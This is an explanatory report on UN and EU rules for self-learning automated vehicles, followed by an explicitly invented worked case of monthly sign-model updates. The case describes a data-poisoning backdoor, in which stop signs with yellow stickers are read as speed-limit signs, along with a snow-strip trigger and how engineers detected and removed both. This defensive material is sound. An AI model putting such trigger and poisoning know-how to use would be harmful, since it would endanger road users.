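Regulation 185 is not yet in force as of early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. In a notice dated 30 July, however, the United Nations (2026) told countries that the regulation will count as adopted only if no more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months. It could therefore take effect at the end of January 2027, which matches the month given in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*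 (2026).

The forum also established a parallel global technical regulation for countries that use other approval systems. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that both texts have the same technical requirements and are consistent with Regulations 155 and 156. Countries must adopt the parallel text into their own law before it is binding. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, predicts that the United States almost certainly won't do so.

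Both texts depend heavily on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), they rely on the safety case, safety management and monitoring more than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley adds that the draft global text set no numerical performance requirements. The rules therefore don't specify a permitted attack success rate, and the manufacturer must choose and defend a limit.

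Neither Sidley nor Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, lists a rule for cars that train themselves. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party heard before May 2021 that regulators still had to address continuous learning in individual vehicles, and in 2026 the group that drafted the driving rules put "system updates and thresholds" on a list for later work.

A separate UN group is preparing a reference document on AI in vehicles. Its April 2026 catalogue matches 23 risks, including data poisoning and changes in data, with guidance from sources such as ISO/PAS 8800. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group acknowledges in its draft that current rules may need evaluation to cover the testing and updating of AI, and it plans to submit the document formally in June 2027.

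Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

Neither article applies directly to a car that needs approval under EU vehicle law, because Article 2 excludes such products from most of the Act. Instead, the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Those requirements include Article 15 but not Article 43, so a carmaker can't rely on the exemption for planned changes. The EU's existing approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already require evidence that the driving system will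 be free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime.

### A worked case with monthly updates

Suppose the manufacturer releases a fully analysed sign model in June and updates it every month. The engineers always fine-tune from the June checkpoint, using the images collected since then and some checked June images. The model does not change between releases. All figures in this example are invented.

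They compare each version with the last fully analysed release and set these limits in advance:

- data drift, *D*, of 1.5
- disagreement, *R*, of 3 per cent, where repeated training alone produces about 1 per cent
- a loss of one percentage point of accuracy for any class or condition
- 10 misread signs among 1,000 stop signs with known stickers

A model that misreads 0.5 per cent of marked signs would exceed the last limit about 1 per cent of the time, and one that misreads 2 per cent would pass about 1 per cent of the time.

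| Version | *D* | *R* | Accuracy on unmarked signs | Marked signs misread | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 1.1 | 1.2% | 96.1% | 4 | Release after routine tests |
| August | 1.1 | 1.5% | 96.3% | 5 | Release after routine tests |
| September | 1.3 | 2.1% | 96.6% | 6 | Release after a full analysis, because of a new labelling contractor |
| October, original | 1.2 | 1.4% | 97.2% | 62 | Block |
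| October, retrained | 1.2 | 1.3% | 96.9% | 5 | Release after a full analysis |
| November | 1.9 | 4.6% | 96.8% | 7 | Release after a full analysis, because of drift |
| December | 1.2 | 1.6% | 97.0% | 6 | Reject a new training method and release a version made with the old one |
| January | 1.3 | 2.2% | 97.2% | 5 | Release to 2 per cent of cars, then roll back |

The original October version was the most accurate so far. It read 120 more of the 20,000 unmarked test signs correctly than September's version, and both drift measures were well within their limits. But it misread 62 marked stop signs, including 58 with yellow stickers that it read as speed-limit signs. The engineers searched the training records and found 180 images of stop signs with yellow stickers that had been labelled as speed-limit signs. These images made up 0.3 per cent of the training images, and all came from the contractor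 hired in September. Accuracy had risen because the contractor's other images were useful.

The engineers first fine-tuned the blocked version on clean images, after which it misread only eight marked signs, within the limit. But when they trained an isolated copy on a few poisoned images, it relearned the backdoor in two epochs, while a clean model needed seven. They discarded that version, removed all the contractor's images and trained again from the June checkpoint. In the same test, the retrained model needed seven epochs to learn the backdoor, so they found no sign of a remaining backdoor.

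September's training data had already included forty of the poisoned images. The September release had passed its full analysis, but a copy of it relearned the backdoor in four epochs. The company revoked the September release so that no car could return to it, and replaced it with the retrained October version.

In November, the first snow raised both *D* and *R* above their limits. The full analysis showed that a white strip, harmless on a dry sign, made the model miss 9 per cent of snowy stop signs. The engineers reduced this to 0.8 per cent by adding correctly labelled examples, and put the strip on the list of known triggers. The October version failed the new test, so the company revoked it too.

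In December, the engineers wanted to penalise changes to important weights so that the model would forget less about summer roads. Because this changed the learning method, it triggered a full analysis. In a test with a harmless backdoor, the attack success rate ended at 71 per cent with the penalty and 9 per cent without it. The engineers dropped the penalty and kept using checked June images to limit forgetting.

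January's version passed every routine test, and the company installed it on 1,000 of the fleet's 50,000 cars. Within five days, those cars braked unexpectedly 31 times, compared with 12 in a matching group that still ran December's version. The company rolled the 1,000 cars back to December's version, which had passed the tests for both the yellow sticker and the white strip.

The engineers traced the braking to a new script that had calculated the stored batch normalisation averages mostly from night images. Nobody had reported the script as a change to the learning method, so the update did not get the full analysis it should have had. The engineers recalculated the averages from a balanced set of images and ran a full analysis on the corrected version. It misread six marked signs, and the company released it in stages two weeks later.
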